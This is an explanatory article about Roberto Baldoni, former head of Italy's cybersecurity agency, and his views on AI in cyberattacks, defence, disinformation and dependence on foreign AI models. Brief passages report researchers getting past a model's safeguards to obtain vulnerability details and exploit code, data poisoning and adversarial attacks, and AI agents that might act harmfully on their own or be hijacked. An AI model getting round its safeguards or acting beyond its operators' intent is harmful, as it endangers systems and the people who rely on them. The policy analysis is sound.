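# Roberto Baldoni on artificial intelligence in cyberattack, cyber defense and national security

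## Who is Roberto Baldoni, and what did he say about AI while he led Italy's cybersecurity agency?

Roberto Baldoni is an Italian computer scientist who served as the first director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, or ACN) from September 2021 to March 2023. He said little about artificial intelligence while in office, and what he did say mostly concerned Europe's failure to build its own. Most of his public statements on the subject come from 2025 and 2026.

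His academic field is distributed systems, software that runs across many machines and has to keep working when some of them break or come under attack. According to *Roberto Baldoni's home page*, he was a full professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome from 2002 to December 2021, on leave for the last four years. According to Sapienza, he also chaired the committee on dependable computing and fault tolerance of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, and founded ITASEC, the Italian conference on cybersecurity. His authority on AI comes from studying how large systems fail and then helping to protect Italy's, rather than from a background in AI research.

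Baldoni moved into government in December 2017, when Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni appointed him deputy director general of the DIS (Dipartimento delle informazioni per la sicurezza), the department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services. According to 5G Italy's *Roberto Baldoni*, a speaker biography from those years, he was responsible for national cybersecurity there and chaired the interministerial board for large cyber crises. He also led the group that drafted the law on the National Security Perimeter for Cyber. Prime Minister Mario Draghi then chose him to set up ACN, where by his own count he recruited the first 170 staff. By 10 March 2023, the Italian technology news site Key4biz was reporting the appointment of his successor, Bruno Frattasi.

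Baldoni is now senior adviser for technology and cybersecurity policy to the Italian ambassador to the United States, according to *Roberto Baldoni* from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. His position is relevant to his recent arguments for technological cooperation between Europe and America, because an embassy exists partly to maintain good relations with its host country. But the job didn't necessarily lead him to those arguments. He was already talking about a technological alliance with the United States in 2021, when he worked in Rome.

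### The agency, the Perimeter and two terms

A decree-law of June 2021 created ACN and gave it duties previously split among several ministries and the DIS. The agency coordinates the cybersecurity work of public bodies, certifies technology, carries out inspections, and can impose penalties. ACN's first annual report to Parliament, *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2021* (2022), also lists the duties that stayed with other bodies: the police investigate computer crime, the defense ministry handles military defense, the intelligence services alone gather intelligence, and the foreign ministry conducts cyber diplomacy. ACN includes CSIRT Italia, the national incident response team, and the CVCN, a center that evaluates and certifies equipment.

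In Decode39's *The Italian road to cyber resilience. An interview with Roberto Baldoni*, from autumn 2021, Baldoni explained why the agency had to be separate from the secret services. He argued that improving the defenses of hospitals and public offices requires an open campaign, while intelligence work depends on confidentiality. He admitted that Italy was late. Germany had opened its agency in 1991 and France in 2006.

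The Perimeter law, a decree-law of September 2019, applies to public and private bodies that provide the state with essential services. They must adopt set security measures and report incidents to the CSIRT, and the CVCN and a network of test laboratories must examine the technology they bring into their strategic systems. In some sectors the law reaches further than NIS, the European Union's directive on network security, under which Italy had listed 465 operators. NIS considers whether an attack would interrupt a service, while under the Perimeter law a breach of confidentiality or integrity is enough, so space infrastructure and high-tech industry can fall within it, as Creatori di Futuro's *Parte il cantiere per costruire il perimetro nazionale di cybersecurity* reported from the ITASEC conference in Ancona in February 2020. About two hundred technicians and lawyers from twenty administrations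 were then still deciding which assets to include first. The CVCN began work only on 1 July 2022.

Baldoni's later writing also uses the terms "frontier model" and "technology stack". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such models. The technology stack is the set of layers that a digital service rests on, from energy and minerals through chips, data centers and networks up to AI models. In the keynote abstract on ARES Conference's *Roberto Baldoni*, a speaker page for a European security conference, he adds two layers above the models: "orchestration", meaning software that coordinates models and other tools, and the platforms that people use. He finds this picture useful because a country can be strong in one layer and wholly dependent on foreigners in the next.

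### AI in the 2018 white book

*The future of Cybersecurity in Italy* (2018), a white book edited by Baldoni, De Nicola and Prinetto, is the fullest treatment of AI from before 2023 with Baldoni's name on it. It sets out what Italian researchers thought the country should do about cyberattacks. More than 120 researchers from about forty institutions contributed, so it is not a record of Baldoni's personal opinions. The editors warn in the preface that they rewrote the submissions heavily and may have distorted some of them. They signed it in January 2018, a few weeks after Baldoni had joined the DIS.

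About five of the more than two hundred pages cover AI, as one of six "enabling technologies" alongside cryptography, blockchain and others. The contributors describe it first as a tool for attackers. Programs can write text that readers can hardly tell from a person's, which makes fake news cheaper to produce. They can build profiles from what people reveal on social networks and use these for phishing, or imitate a human voice on the telephone. They can also search software for vulnerabilities automatically, which had until then required skilled people. These concerns were published almost five years before ChatGPT was released, and they have held up well.

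The contributors also describe AI as a target, with weaknesses unlike those of ordinary software. An attacker can corrupt what the system learns from instead of finding a programming error. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users drew into offensive conversations until it began to post racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut it down within hours. Image recognition systems can also be made to misclassify a picture by changing a few bits of it, and in a self-driving car that error leads to the wrong action.

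For defense, they propose "biasing the battlefield", which means arranging conditions in the defender's favor beforehand. If security is a long game between intelligent programs on both sides, a defender who only reacts to attackers and patches each hole will always be behind. Their example is spam filtering, where a large centralized mail system has met similar attacks before and has a great deal of data to train its filter. They also want researchers to combine machine learning with explicit rules and stored knowledge, partly because a system that learns without such checks can go wrong as Tay did, and partly because nobody can see well into the "black box" of a learned model.

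The AI chapter's recommendations are much vaguer than its description of the threats. It recommends that scientists keep ethics in mind, publish openly and prefer safe approaches, and that policymakers work with engineers on malicious uses. It proposes no duty for the firms that make AI systems and doesn't discuss which country those firms belong to, although the book's closing recommendations include a section on national technology. The book does not yet connect AI with dependence on foreign suppliers, which became Baldoni's main subject as director.

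### What he said in speeches and interviews

His clearest early statement on AI and cyberattacks comes from his DIS years. At ITASEC 2019 in Pisa, he presented a first draft of a national cybersecurity strategy. The Italian news site OFCS quoted him as saying there that cybercrime would accelerate and would keep accelerating in the following years with artificial intelligence. He made the remark well before generative AI was a public topic, but it was a single sentence and he did not explain how AI would contribute. A year later in Ancona, he spoke of "national strategic digital autonomy". He said that there were many technologies, and that Italy had to work out which ones were fundamental to it and develop those.

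AI was a minor theme for Baldoni once he became director. He focused far more on cloud computing, chips, recruitment, the spending of European recovery funds and, from early 2022, attacks linked to Russia's war on Ukraine.

In October 2021 Baldoni gave a video address to a conference in Rome on corporate and collective security, organized by the firm Humint Consulting. Cybersecurity Italia's *Cloud nazionale, Roberto Baldoni* quotes him as saying that Italy was able to develop "trusted" technology and so control its own data, and that this was the agency's first objective. He was discussing the national cloud, the infrastructure meant to hold public administrations' data. He later built a doctrine of trusted technologies with AI at its center, but in this address "trusted" referred to servers and data. On 18 November 2021 Key4biz published his warning that Europe was twenty years behind on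 chips and cloud and risked losing its digital sovereignty, its ability to decide for itself how the technology it relies on is used.

Baldoni mentioned AI once in his Decode39 interview that autumn. Asked whether Europe and the United States could be allies in digital matters, he said yes, provided that each side's needs counted, but he added that Europe lacked autonomy: "We do not have competitive European companies in cloud technology or artificial intelligence." He said Europe struggled to turn research into business, and that without major companies of its own, or at least more autonomy, it would find it harder to build the foundations for a full technological alliance with America. Regulation would not make up for this, he said, because Europe had to export technology as well as values and rules.

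In the same interview, he wanted to keep two questions separate, a distinction that matters for his later views. The first was whether a device is secure, which he said Italy should check whoever the supplier is, with ACN responsible. The second was whether the supplier itself deserves trust, which he called technological risk and said required a debate among several institutions. Deciding whether to rely on a supplier's country is a political judgment rather than an engineering test, and at this stage he did not claim it for his agency.

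By 2022 he was more willing to discuss the political side. In April, when the digital minister Vittorio Colao put Italy's dependence on foreign telecom and cloud suppliers at up to 60 percent, Baldoni described the risk as both technological and geopolitical. In August, in Decode39's *Cybersecurity, EU funds and Russia. An interview with Italy’s cyber czar*, he said that Italy had to become less dependent on other countries by developing Italian and European technology "from microchips to AI and the cloud". He added that Italy could not make everything, so it had to be able to analyze foreign equipment and import what carried the least risk, including geopolitical risk. This was the closest he came in office to a policy on AI, though he mentioned AI only as one of several technologies. When the same interview turned to actual attacks, he discussed ransomware (malicious software that locks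 a victim's data until the victim pays) and Russian hackers who had tried for sixteen hours to flood the agency's systems with traffic, but he did not mention AI in connection with either.

Baldoni added little about AI in his other speeches. In a passage from his Cybersecurity 360 Summit address, quoted in Damiano Verzulli's mailing-list post *Roberto Baldoni (Agenzia per la sicurezza cibernetica) sul futuro della cybersecurity*, he described the agency as an "enzyme" for partnerships between the state and private firms to develop a workforce and technology. At Italian Tech Week in autumn 2022, he said of Europe's technological capacity, "We have been napping a bit too much on this." Decode39's *How Italy shielded the elections in cyberspace* reports that speech and the "war room" he had set up to protect that September's general election. Of his known activities as director, the war room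 came closest to dealing with disinformation, but the threats described in the article are cyberattacks, and it doesn't mention synthetic video or machine-written propaganda.

### AI in the official texts

Official documents from this period state the government's or the agency's position, which wasn't necessarily Baldoni's, but he led the work on the most important one, the Italian government's *National Cybersecurity Strategy 2022–2026* (2022). ACN drafted it, and the prime minister adopted it in May 2022. Its introduction lists AI among "emerging and disruptive technologies", between blockchain and quantum computing. It then gives risks for the whole list, putting technological dependence and the loss of the state's strategic autonomy before human error and hostile attack. Baldoni gave these risks a similar order of emphasis in his interviews.

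The plan that accompanies the strategy, the Italian government's *Strategia nazionale di cybersicurezza 2022–2026 Piano di implementazione* (2022), is more specific about the role of AI. It sets out 82 measures and names the bodies responsible for them. Measure 30 assigns ACN to build a "HyperSOC", a system that collects security events from many sources and uses machine learning, among other means, to detect complex attack patterns early. Measure 32 adds a high-performance computing facility, with AI-based simulations to help predict the effects of an attack on many systems at once. Both measures use AI for defense. Measure 48, on developing national and European technology, lists cloud and edge computing, blockchain and space as examples, but not AI.

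Measure 24 is devoted to disinformation, but the government gave the lead on it to its department for information and publishing and to the DIS. ACN is only one of several other interested bodies, which may be part of why Baldoni said so little about fake content as director.

Neither ACN's annual report on 2021 nor its *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2022* (2023) has a heading on AI in its table of contents, though both have one on ransomware. The second also has a chapter on strategic autonomy, which covers cloud, support for companies and research, workforce and public awareness. Frattasi, who wrote the report's introduction after taking over from Baldoni, said that access to technologies, "especially emerging ones", helps determine how nations rank, but he didn't single out AI.

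This is largely a matter of timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baldoni left about four months later. While he was still in office, the Italian security site SecurityInfo.it published an article on the chatbot on 17 January 2023, filed under malware and threats. Baldoni seems to have made no public remark on ChatGPT in those months, or on deepfakes at any point in his term. The agency took up AI after he left. It now oversees the AI market in Italy and compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to FBK Magazine, published by a research foundation in Trento. The opening chapter of ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026) begins with Italy's new law on artificial intelligence.

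## How does he think AI changes cyberattacks, disinformation and defense?

Since leaving ACN, Baldoni has argued that AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper to repeat, and that defenders will need AI agents to keep up. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. He is much less precise about disinformation than about agents. He says that AI makes manipulation more effective but barely explains how. Evidence from late 2026 supports his claims about speed and cost, but it also suggests that ordinary security measures would still stop most AI-assisted attacks.

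Baldoni gave his most recent account on 28 November 2026 in *L’IA sta cambiando il paradigma della sicurezza* (Rossi, 2026), an interview for the Italian magazine Formiche. He said he had never seen technology change so quickly in his career as a computer scientist. He said AI was speeding up both the evolution of software and the attacks, and that a run of malfunctions and cyberattacks in the preceding days had shown how fragile digital infrastructure already was. He listed several pressures on democracies, including an information space open to manipulation, labor markets and legal systems that struggle to keep pace, and the concentration of technological power in a few companies. He said people's fears deserved sincere answers rather than reassurance.

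He still called himself an optimist. He cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. A mathematician and an AI system produced the proof together, and it was announced on 20 November. He expected further breakthroughs in medicine and energy, but said it was time to fasten seat belts in the meantime.

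### Autonomy, speed and scale

Baldoni did not say in that answer how AI speeds up an attack, but he had explained it in September in *Fighting AI with AI*, an opinion article for CEPA (Baldoni, 2026). He argued that AI upsets the usual cooperation between governments and companies through its "autonomy, speed, and scale". An autonomous agent can plan, use tools, retry after a failure and keep working toward its goal at machine speed, without step-by-step human direction. It is also easy to copy, so many agents can spread across networks and borders before a government has assembled its defenses.

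AI agents presumably save attackers mainly skilled labor, since a person no longer has to direct each step. Baldoni doesn't put it that way, and he gives no figures for how much time or money an agent saves. He cites security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as early warnings. All were connected with the testing of models, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of what criminals or hostile states were doing with them.

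Other specialists had reached a similar view by January. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) attributed the progress of agents more to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, than to larger models. They thought AI systems were still unreliable over long tasks, but that even short periods of autonomy might be enough to speed up cyber operations and lower the cost of sophisticated attacks. Baldoni's argument therefore doesn't depend on an agent that can run a whole campaign alone, because one that reliably does an hour of a skilled person's work already makes attacks cheaper.

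Four days before the Formiche interview, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

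This closely matches Baldoni's description of speed and cost, but it weakens the case for some of his remedies. If ordinary good practice defeats nearly all of these attacks, most organizations should start with that, and the argument for defensive agents depends on the remaining attacks or on worse ones to come.

The rise may be steep, judging by figures from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them out, and one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

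Attacks that take less effort are likely to hurt small organizations most. Massimiliano Cannata had interviewed Baldoni for issue 4 of 2025 of *Cybertrends*, an Italian cybersecurity magazine, with questions that drew on Baldoni's book *Sovranità digitale* ("Digital Sovereignty"). Baldoni said that countries were better prepared for cyberattacks than ten years earlier, thanks to national agencies, rules on critical systems and NIS2, the successor to the NIS directive, but that small and medium-sized firms remained vulnerable. Such a firm may not have been worth a week of a skilled attacker's time, but an agent can try thousands of firms with little effort from the attacker.

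### Fragile infrastructure, with or without an attacker

In the Formiche interview, Baldoni grouped together "malfunctions and attacks", which need different remedies. The best-known American outages of that month were malfunctions. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours after a telecommunications problem disrupted radio and radar information. Edwards (2026), in *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*, reported about 12,000 cancellations that day and quoted the FAA as saying there was "no indication that this was a cyberattack". Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, which had outages around the same time, ruled out attacks. Officials had found no common cause.

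The official explanation was mundane, according to Rahmanan's *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (2026). A contractor was installing a router in Arkansas when excessive traffic, with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, overwhelmed the aging network. The instability spread to 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centers, but about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. KQED's *Why the US Air Traffic Control System Still Relies on an 'Antique'* (2026) traced the start of the outage to a fiber-optic upgrade that industry experts considered long overdue.

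These events support Baldoni's point about fragility but provide little evidence about AI-assisted attacks. They may be more relevant to the other half of his claim, that AI speeds up the evolution of software. He did not explain why faster change should worry people responsible for infrastructure, but the likely reason is that every change to a large system can break something that depends on it. If AI multiplies the number of changes and testing doesn't keep up, outages could become more common even without attackers. The FAA failure began with a change to equipment on an old network, and the official account does not attribute it to AI-written code. We would need a record of outages over several years, sorted by cause, to know whether AI is making them more frequent, and Baldoni cited none.

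He has also argued that AI agents make the cause of an incident harder to establish. In his CEPA article he wrote that investigators must determine whether someone ordered an agent's harmful behavior or whether the agent acted unexpectedly on its own, malfunctioned or was hijacked. Governments already hide behind proxies and false-flag operations, which make an attack look like someone else's work, and when an agent is involved it is also possible that nobody intended the damage.

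This matters for deterrence, because a government can hardly threaten retaliation if it doesn't know whom to blame, or whether anyone is to blame. The experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists also listed escalation and attribution among the new difficulties. Baldoni's article offers no technical method for telling the possibilities apart. Investigators could start with the records of the company that hosted the agent, if there was such a company and it kept them.

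### AI systems as targets

In the Cybertrends interview, Baldoni said that attackers gain new targets as hospitals, banks and power networks adopt AI. He discussed this more fully than the use of AI as a weapon. Models depend on huge quantities of data and on complex cloud infrastructure, he said, so attackers can steal a model, poison its training data, manipulate its outputs, or compromise the computers that train or run it.

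The 2018 white book had already described attacks that poison data and mislead image recognition. Baldoni added that the threat was moving up the supply chain to the software frameworks, code libraries, open-source models and specialized chips from which companies assemble AI systems. He compared this shift to what had already happened in conventional computing. He left the attacker's advantage implicit, which is that one corrupted component can reach every organization that builds on it.

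He expected the damage to become more physical as AI spreads, with attacks that could block a hospital, destabilize a financial market or disturb an energy network. He gave no example of an attack on an AI model doing any of these things, so this is a forecast. Part of it has support from people who study AI laboratories. Participants whose views the Federation of American Scientists reported worried that many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a startup, even though their model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do, were gaining strategic value.

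Baldoni's remedy is security "by design", which means building protection into an AI system when engineers design, train, deploy, update and audit it. He said cybersecurity would stop being one layer of the technology stack and become the "connective tissue" of the whole digital ecosystem. The idea is sensible, but he did not say which protections should come first, or what a hospital should do about a model it bought and cannot inspect.

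### Disinformation and cognitive manipulation

Baldoni's claims about disinformation are his boldest and least developed. He told Cybertrends that synthetic content (text, sound, images or video generated by AI) makes cognitive manipulation, which "directly strikes our minds", exponentially more effective. He didn't explain whether this is because synthetic content is cheaper, more convincing, easier to tailor to each reader or more plentiful. He called such manipulation a systemic threat to democracy and national security.

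These possibilities call for different responses. If the problem is volume, platforms can look for coordinated accounts. If it is realism, proof of where a video came from becomes more useful. Tailored persuasion is harder to notice, since each person may see a different message. The 2018 white book was more specific on this point than Baldoni was in 2025, because it at least identified the lower cost of writing fake news and the use of personal profiles.

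He also offered no measurement to support "exponentially". AI has made false material cheaper to produce, but that doesn't establish that more people believe it or change their vote because of it. Supporting his claim would require comparing how synthetic material and older propaganda affect people's beliefs. Without that comparison, the claim is best read as a warning about a trend.

His classification of threats places disinformation in a wider setting. In his books and lectures, he said, he distinguishes four families:

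- cyberattacks by states, criminals and activists;
- threats to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of a supply chain;
- threats from disruptive technologies, namely AI and quantum computers;
- social, economic and industrial threats, which include disinformation, control of international technical standards, predatory practices such as hostile purchases of critical national assets, and shortages of skilled workers.

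AI and disinformation thus fall into separate families, although synthetic content connects them. Baldoni regards disinformation as part of a continuous "hybrid war" that began more than ten years ago, in which states also use rare earths, chips and cloud services to pressure one another. He wants democracies to treat economic security, technological development and the security of information as one front. He also said they were unprepared for cognitive attacks, and judged their readiness for ordinary cyberattacks less harshly.

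### Defense at machine speed

In the CEPA article, Baldoni argued that a defense that waits for a person to approve each step will be too slow against an attack that moves at machine speed. The defender's AI agent might have to cut connections, cancel logins, quarantine machines or reroute traffic within moments. He wants governments to authorize limited categories of action in advance, an aim he called "operational freedom within predefined political limits". Entering the systems of an adversary or a third country would still require specific government approval.

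He gave a separate role to companies that host AI agents. In an ordinary cyberattack, a telecom or cloud company controls the infrastructure under attack. When the attacker is an AI agent running on a company's servers, that company may control the attacker as well. It could then cut off the agent's access, suspend it or put it in a safe mode, under thresholds governments had set beforehand. Public authorities would take over if containing the agent required more than these narrow, reversible steps.

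This plan has a gap, given the British findings. A company can stop an agent that runs on its own servers, and it can close an account if it discovers that someone has resold access, but it cannot stop an open model that an attacker has downloaded and runs on a private machine. Cheap open models were one of the two sources of AI that the National Cyber Security Centre described, so the hosting company's switch would have no effect on an important part of the problem. Defensive agents on the victim's side would still help against attacks that use these models.

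Baldoni's main example of private defense is Ukraine. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks, warned Kyiv and sent out new protections through its Defender security service. Ukraine also moved critical government data into commercial clouds abroad. The episode shows how much a state at war can depend on a company's systems and staff. It less strongly supports his further claim that AI requires private firms "not only to build the weapons, but to operate them", since nothing in his account involves an autonomous AI agent.

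The defensive agent itself can also be a danger. In the Cybertrends interview, Baldoni had warned that a country that doesn't train enough specialists must either import them or delegate control to machines, and that if it delegates, machine errors become more frequent, more damaging and harder to manage. He called the shortage of highly specialized workers "the mother of all threats", citing four million science and technology graduates in China in 2024 against 750,000 in the United States.

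That warning applies to his later proposal. An agent that wrongly isolates a hospital's network can do harm in the minutes before anyone reverses the decision. He addresses part of the problem by insisting on narrow powers and on governments with enough expertise to judge what companies tell them. He has not said how accurate an agent must be before a government authorizes it, or who pays when it shuts down the wrong system.

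He also wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures for containing attacks, sharing information and deploying defensive agents, with NATO and the EU helping to align them. His reason is that an attack may pass through a model, a cloud service and a data center in different countries, and a defender with authority in only one country can stop only part of it.

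### Cryptography

On 5 December 2026, a week after the Formiche interview, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). It announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, the companies had each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

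In 2025 Baldoni had listed both AI and quantum computers as disruptive technologies, and had said that countries were unprepared for quantum computers. Specialists fear them chiefly because a powerful enough one could break widely used encryption. The December discoveries needed no quantum computer and came from the kind of mathematical ability that Baldoni had just cited as grounds for optimism, when he praised the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

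They also differ from the attacks that Britain's agency described in November as faster and cheaper but not new. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that this discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Ordinary good practice cannot repair a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so organizations have to replace the algorithm.

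Replacing encryption protects only data encrypted afterward. In *Chi leggerà il nostro passato?*, which Formiche published on the day of the joint statement, Volpi (2026) imagines that in about ten years, on the eve of a new crisis in the Mediterranean, a foreign government reads Italian dispatches from an earlier crisis. It learns which contact Rome trusted when every other channel had closed, and what an ally had asked Italy to do. If an adversary has already copied such messages, changing the encryption in 2027 will not protect them.

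## Why does he see dependence on foreign AI models as a security risk?

Baldoni thinks that when a country relies on foreign AI, a government or company abroad can cut off its access or demand concessions for keeping it. He wants democracies to depend on one another rather than on China or a few very large companies, but he doesn't conclude that Italy or Europe should build everything at home. The hardest test of depending on other democracies came in June 2026, when an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all users, including those in allied countries.

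### From oil to the technology stack

In Politecnico di Milano's interview *Digital sovereignty*, Baldoni said that energy was the critical resource of the last century and is still critical, but that the whole technology stack is now critical too, because the economy and much of everyday life run on it. Oil reached a country through fairly simple, linear supply chains, whereas each layer of the stack has its own global supply chain, so a political decision about one sector in one country can affect people on the other side of the world.

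He gave no example there, but chipmaking machines show how this could happen. The Dutch company ASML leads the market in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If a government restricted ASML's exports, chipmakers in Asia might have to cut production, and data centers elsewhere would then get fewer chips. A hospital that uses an AI service could then pay more for it, even if the hospital has never dealt with ASML.

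AI models depend on all the layers beneath them, and they add the risk that a supplier will cut off access immediately. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, on computers they don't control, and a country can't stockpile access to a hosted model the way it can stockpile oil for an embargo.

Baldoni and Di Luna (2025) argue in *Sovereignty in the digital era* that digital sovereignty relies on a nation's "continuous access to dependable technological capabilities" for storing, transferring and processing the data it produces. The technology must therefore remain available and work as it should. Cyberattacks, supply chain tampering, and political or economic actions can all threaten either condition. Under this definition, as in the engineering of dependable systems, a government order and a cyberattack are possible causes of the same failure.

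Baldoni defines strategic autonomy as the ability to make independent choices within an interdependent system, free from coercion. The definition comes from *Freedom will be defended in the tech stack*, an essay for Formiche that Decode39 republished in English. He told Politecnico di Milano that a country gains negotiating power as it becomes more involved in global supply chains, so it can be fairly autonomous without owning every layer of the tech stack.

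On 19 June 2026, the Italian technology news site CorCom published remarks by Baldoni under a headline stating that sovereignty runs through the technology stack. According to Lanzarone's summary in *Baldoni* (2026), he measures power by control of the whole architecture, from research and standards to critical supply chains. Even the United States and China, which are industrial rivals across that architecture, are still tied to each other by commercial interests.

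### China and the private champions

Baldoni identifies two threats in his essay. One comes from authoritarian powers, led by China, which combine state policy, industry and research to dominate standards, platforms and critical components. The other comes from a few private companies that can control connectivity, cloud services and AI together. He fears divided democracies will be caught between the two.

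His case against China concerns both coercion and values. He told the Italian Senate that the winners of the technological race would set future standards and export their models of "technological governance and surveillance", as Decode39's *The limits of tech sovereignty in a fragmented world* reported. *Freedom vs. Control* (Baldoni, deGarmo and Khodorkovsky, 2026) likewise describes a contest between systems that use technology to expand freedom and those that use it to entrench control.

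The coercion argument is strong for minerals and components, which a state can stop exporting, but weaker for many Chinese AI models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Singapore's national AI program, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense and security institute RUSI. Beijing cannot switch off a copy already running on a server in Singapore. Such a model could still contain hidden flaws or political bias, and its developer could stop publishing new versions. But if the only concern is continued access, a downloaded Chinese model is safer than a hosted American one. Baldoni does not discuss this trade-off in the essay or the Politecnico interview.

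The threat from private companies develops more gradually. A government or firm buys connectivity, cloud and AI from the same supplier because the package is cheap and works well. After some years the buyer may have no practical alternative, and the supplier can then set terms that a government would normally set. Baldoni describes this as economic efficiency turning into "de facto political power". He names no company in the essay and gives no example of one using this power against a state. Elsewhere he has discussed Ukraine's wartime reliance on Microsoft, which is an example of dependence without abuse.

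### What makes a technology trusted

Baldoni's remedy is to use what he calls trusted technologies, whose supply chains lie in democratic countries that follow the rule of law. He also wants verifiable suppliers, transparent supply chains, and open, reversible standards. He doesn't define "reversible", but it presumably means that a customer can change suppliers without rebuilding everything. He thinks no single company should control both the most valuable inputs and the customers who depend on them.

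The most concrete requirement is contestability. Baldoni says a company that builds its own service on a purchased component must be able to audit the component, challenge it, and take the dispute to a judge, which requires the supplier to operate within a democratic legal system. A supplier that passes every technical test could therefore still fail this requirement if its customers have no independent court to turn to. In 2021 he had left institutions to debate whether a supplier was trustworthy, and contestability gives them a criterion for deciding.

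In *The New AI Doctrine*, a Newsweek opinion article, Baldoni and Len Khodorkovsky tried to give buyers a way to measure trust. Khodorkovsky is a former American diplomat who advises the chairman of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University. They recommend the institute's Global Trusted Tech Standard, which assesses the democratic governance behind a product as well as its technical quality. They also want "democratic coupling", in which allied countries pool computing power, minerals, capital, research and skilled workers without renegotiating trust for each transaction.

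They present Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, as the start of such a system. At its Washington summit, 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI, and the EU takes part. A Pax Silica project in Panama is developing a platform to verify the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment passing through the country. The G7 is working on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the models, datasets and other components in a system. These measures could help a buyer find out what it depends on but would not guarantee continued access.

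The authors have an interest in the standard they recommend. Baldoni's speaker biography for the ARES conference says he holds a leadership role at the Krach Institute himself, though his byline in the Newsweek article gives only his former Italian posts. They also welcome the Trusted Tech Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, the kind of companies whose concentrated power worries Baldoni. They do warn that public sovereignty could give way to "private sovereignty" if technology giants define trust for themselves, so they recommend a standard that outsiders can assess and contest.

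Baldoni cites 5G mobile networks as evidence that the approach can work. The Newsweek article credits the Clean Network, a 2020 American diplomatic campaign, with aligning 60 countries and more than 200 telecom companies around trusted suppliers. Khodorkovsky was well placed to know the campaign because he had served as deputy assistant secretary of state for digital strategy, but he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

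The 5G precedent is only partly relevant to AI. Countries that wanted to avoid Chinese 5G equipment could buy from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland, but democracies have far less choice of frontier models from outside the United States. An antenna also keeps working for a time after its maker falls out with the buyer's government, while access to a hosted model can be cut off the same day. The 5G campaign showed that democracies can jointly reject a supplier they distrust, but not whether they can rely on one another for something that only one of them makes.

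### Why he opposes European self-sufficiency

Baldoni objects to a wholly European stack on grounds of cost, quality and scale. He told Politecnico di Milano that producing everything in one territory would cost more, because global supply chains developed to keep prices down. The result would not necessarily be better, since large scale improves quality as well as lowering costs. In the essay he calls a European digital sovereignty detached from the United States another strategic mistake. He also warned the Senate that countries pursuing autonomy without enough scale could end up relying on foreign technologies that their companies still need, without having control over them.

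He makes an exception for some areas of national and European security, where he wants stacks that are as independent as possible. For civilian uses, he prefers that Europe make itself hard to replace. ASML is his model because other countries' chip industries need its machines. He adds that Europe has skilled workers, strengths in microelectronics and 6G, and about a fifth of world demand for advanced digital technologies. He argues that the United States needs these too, and that without the EU it would struggle to reduce its dependence on China for critical minerals.

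Baldoni's program is more industrial than regulatory. He wants simpler European rules and continent-wide industrial policy, partly because he thinks many digital regulations have hurt European companies and increased their dependence. In the abstract of his keynote, *Strategic autonomy in the age of AI*, he argues that self-sufficiency would leave democracies open to coercion by autocracies or technology giants, but he doesn't mention coercion by another democracy.

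### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organizations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary.

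According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter" that required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring the models. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models remained available.

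The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that less capable models, including some from competitors, could do the same. A senior White House official, however, told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

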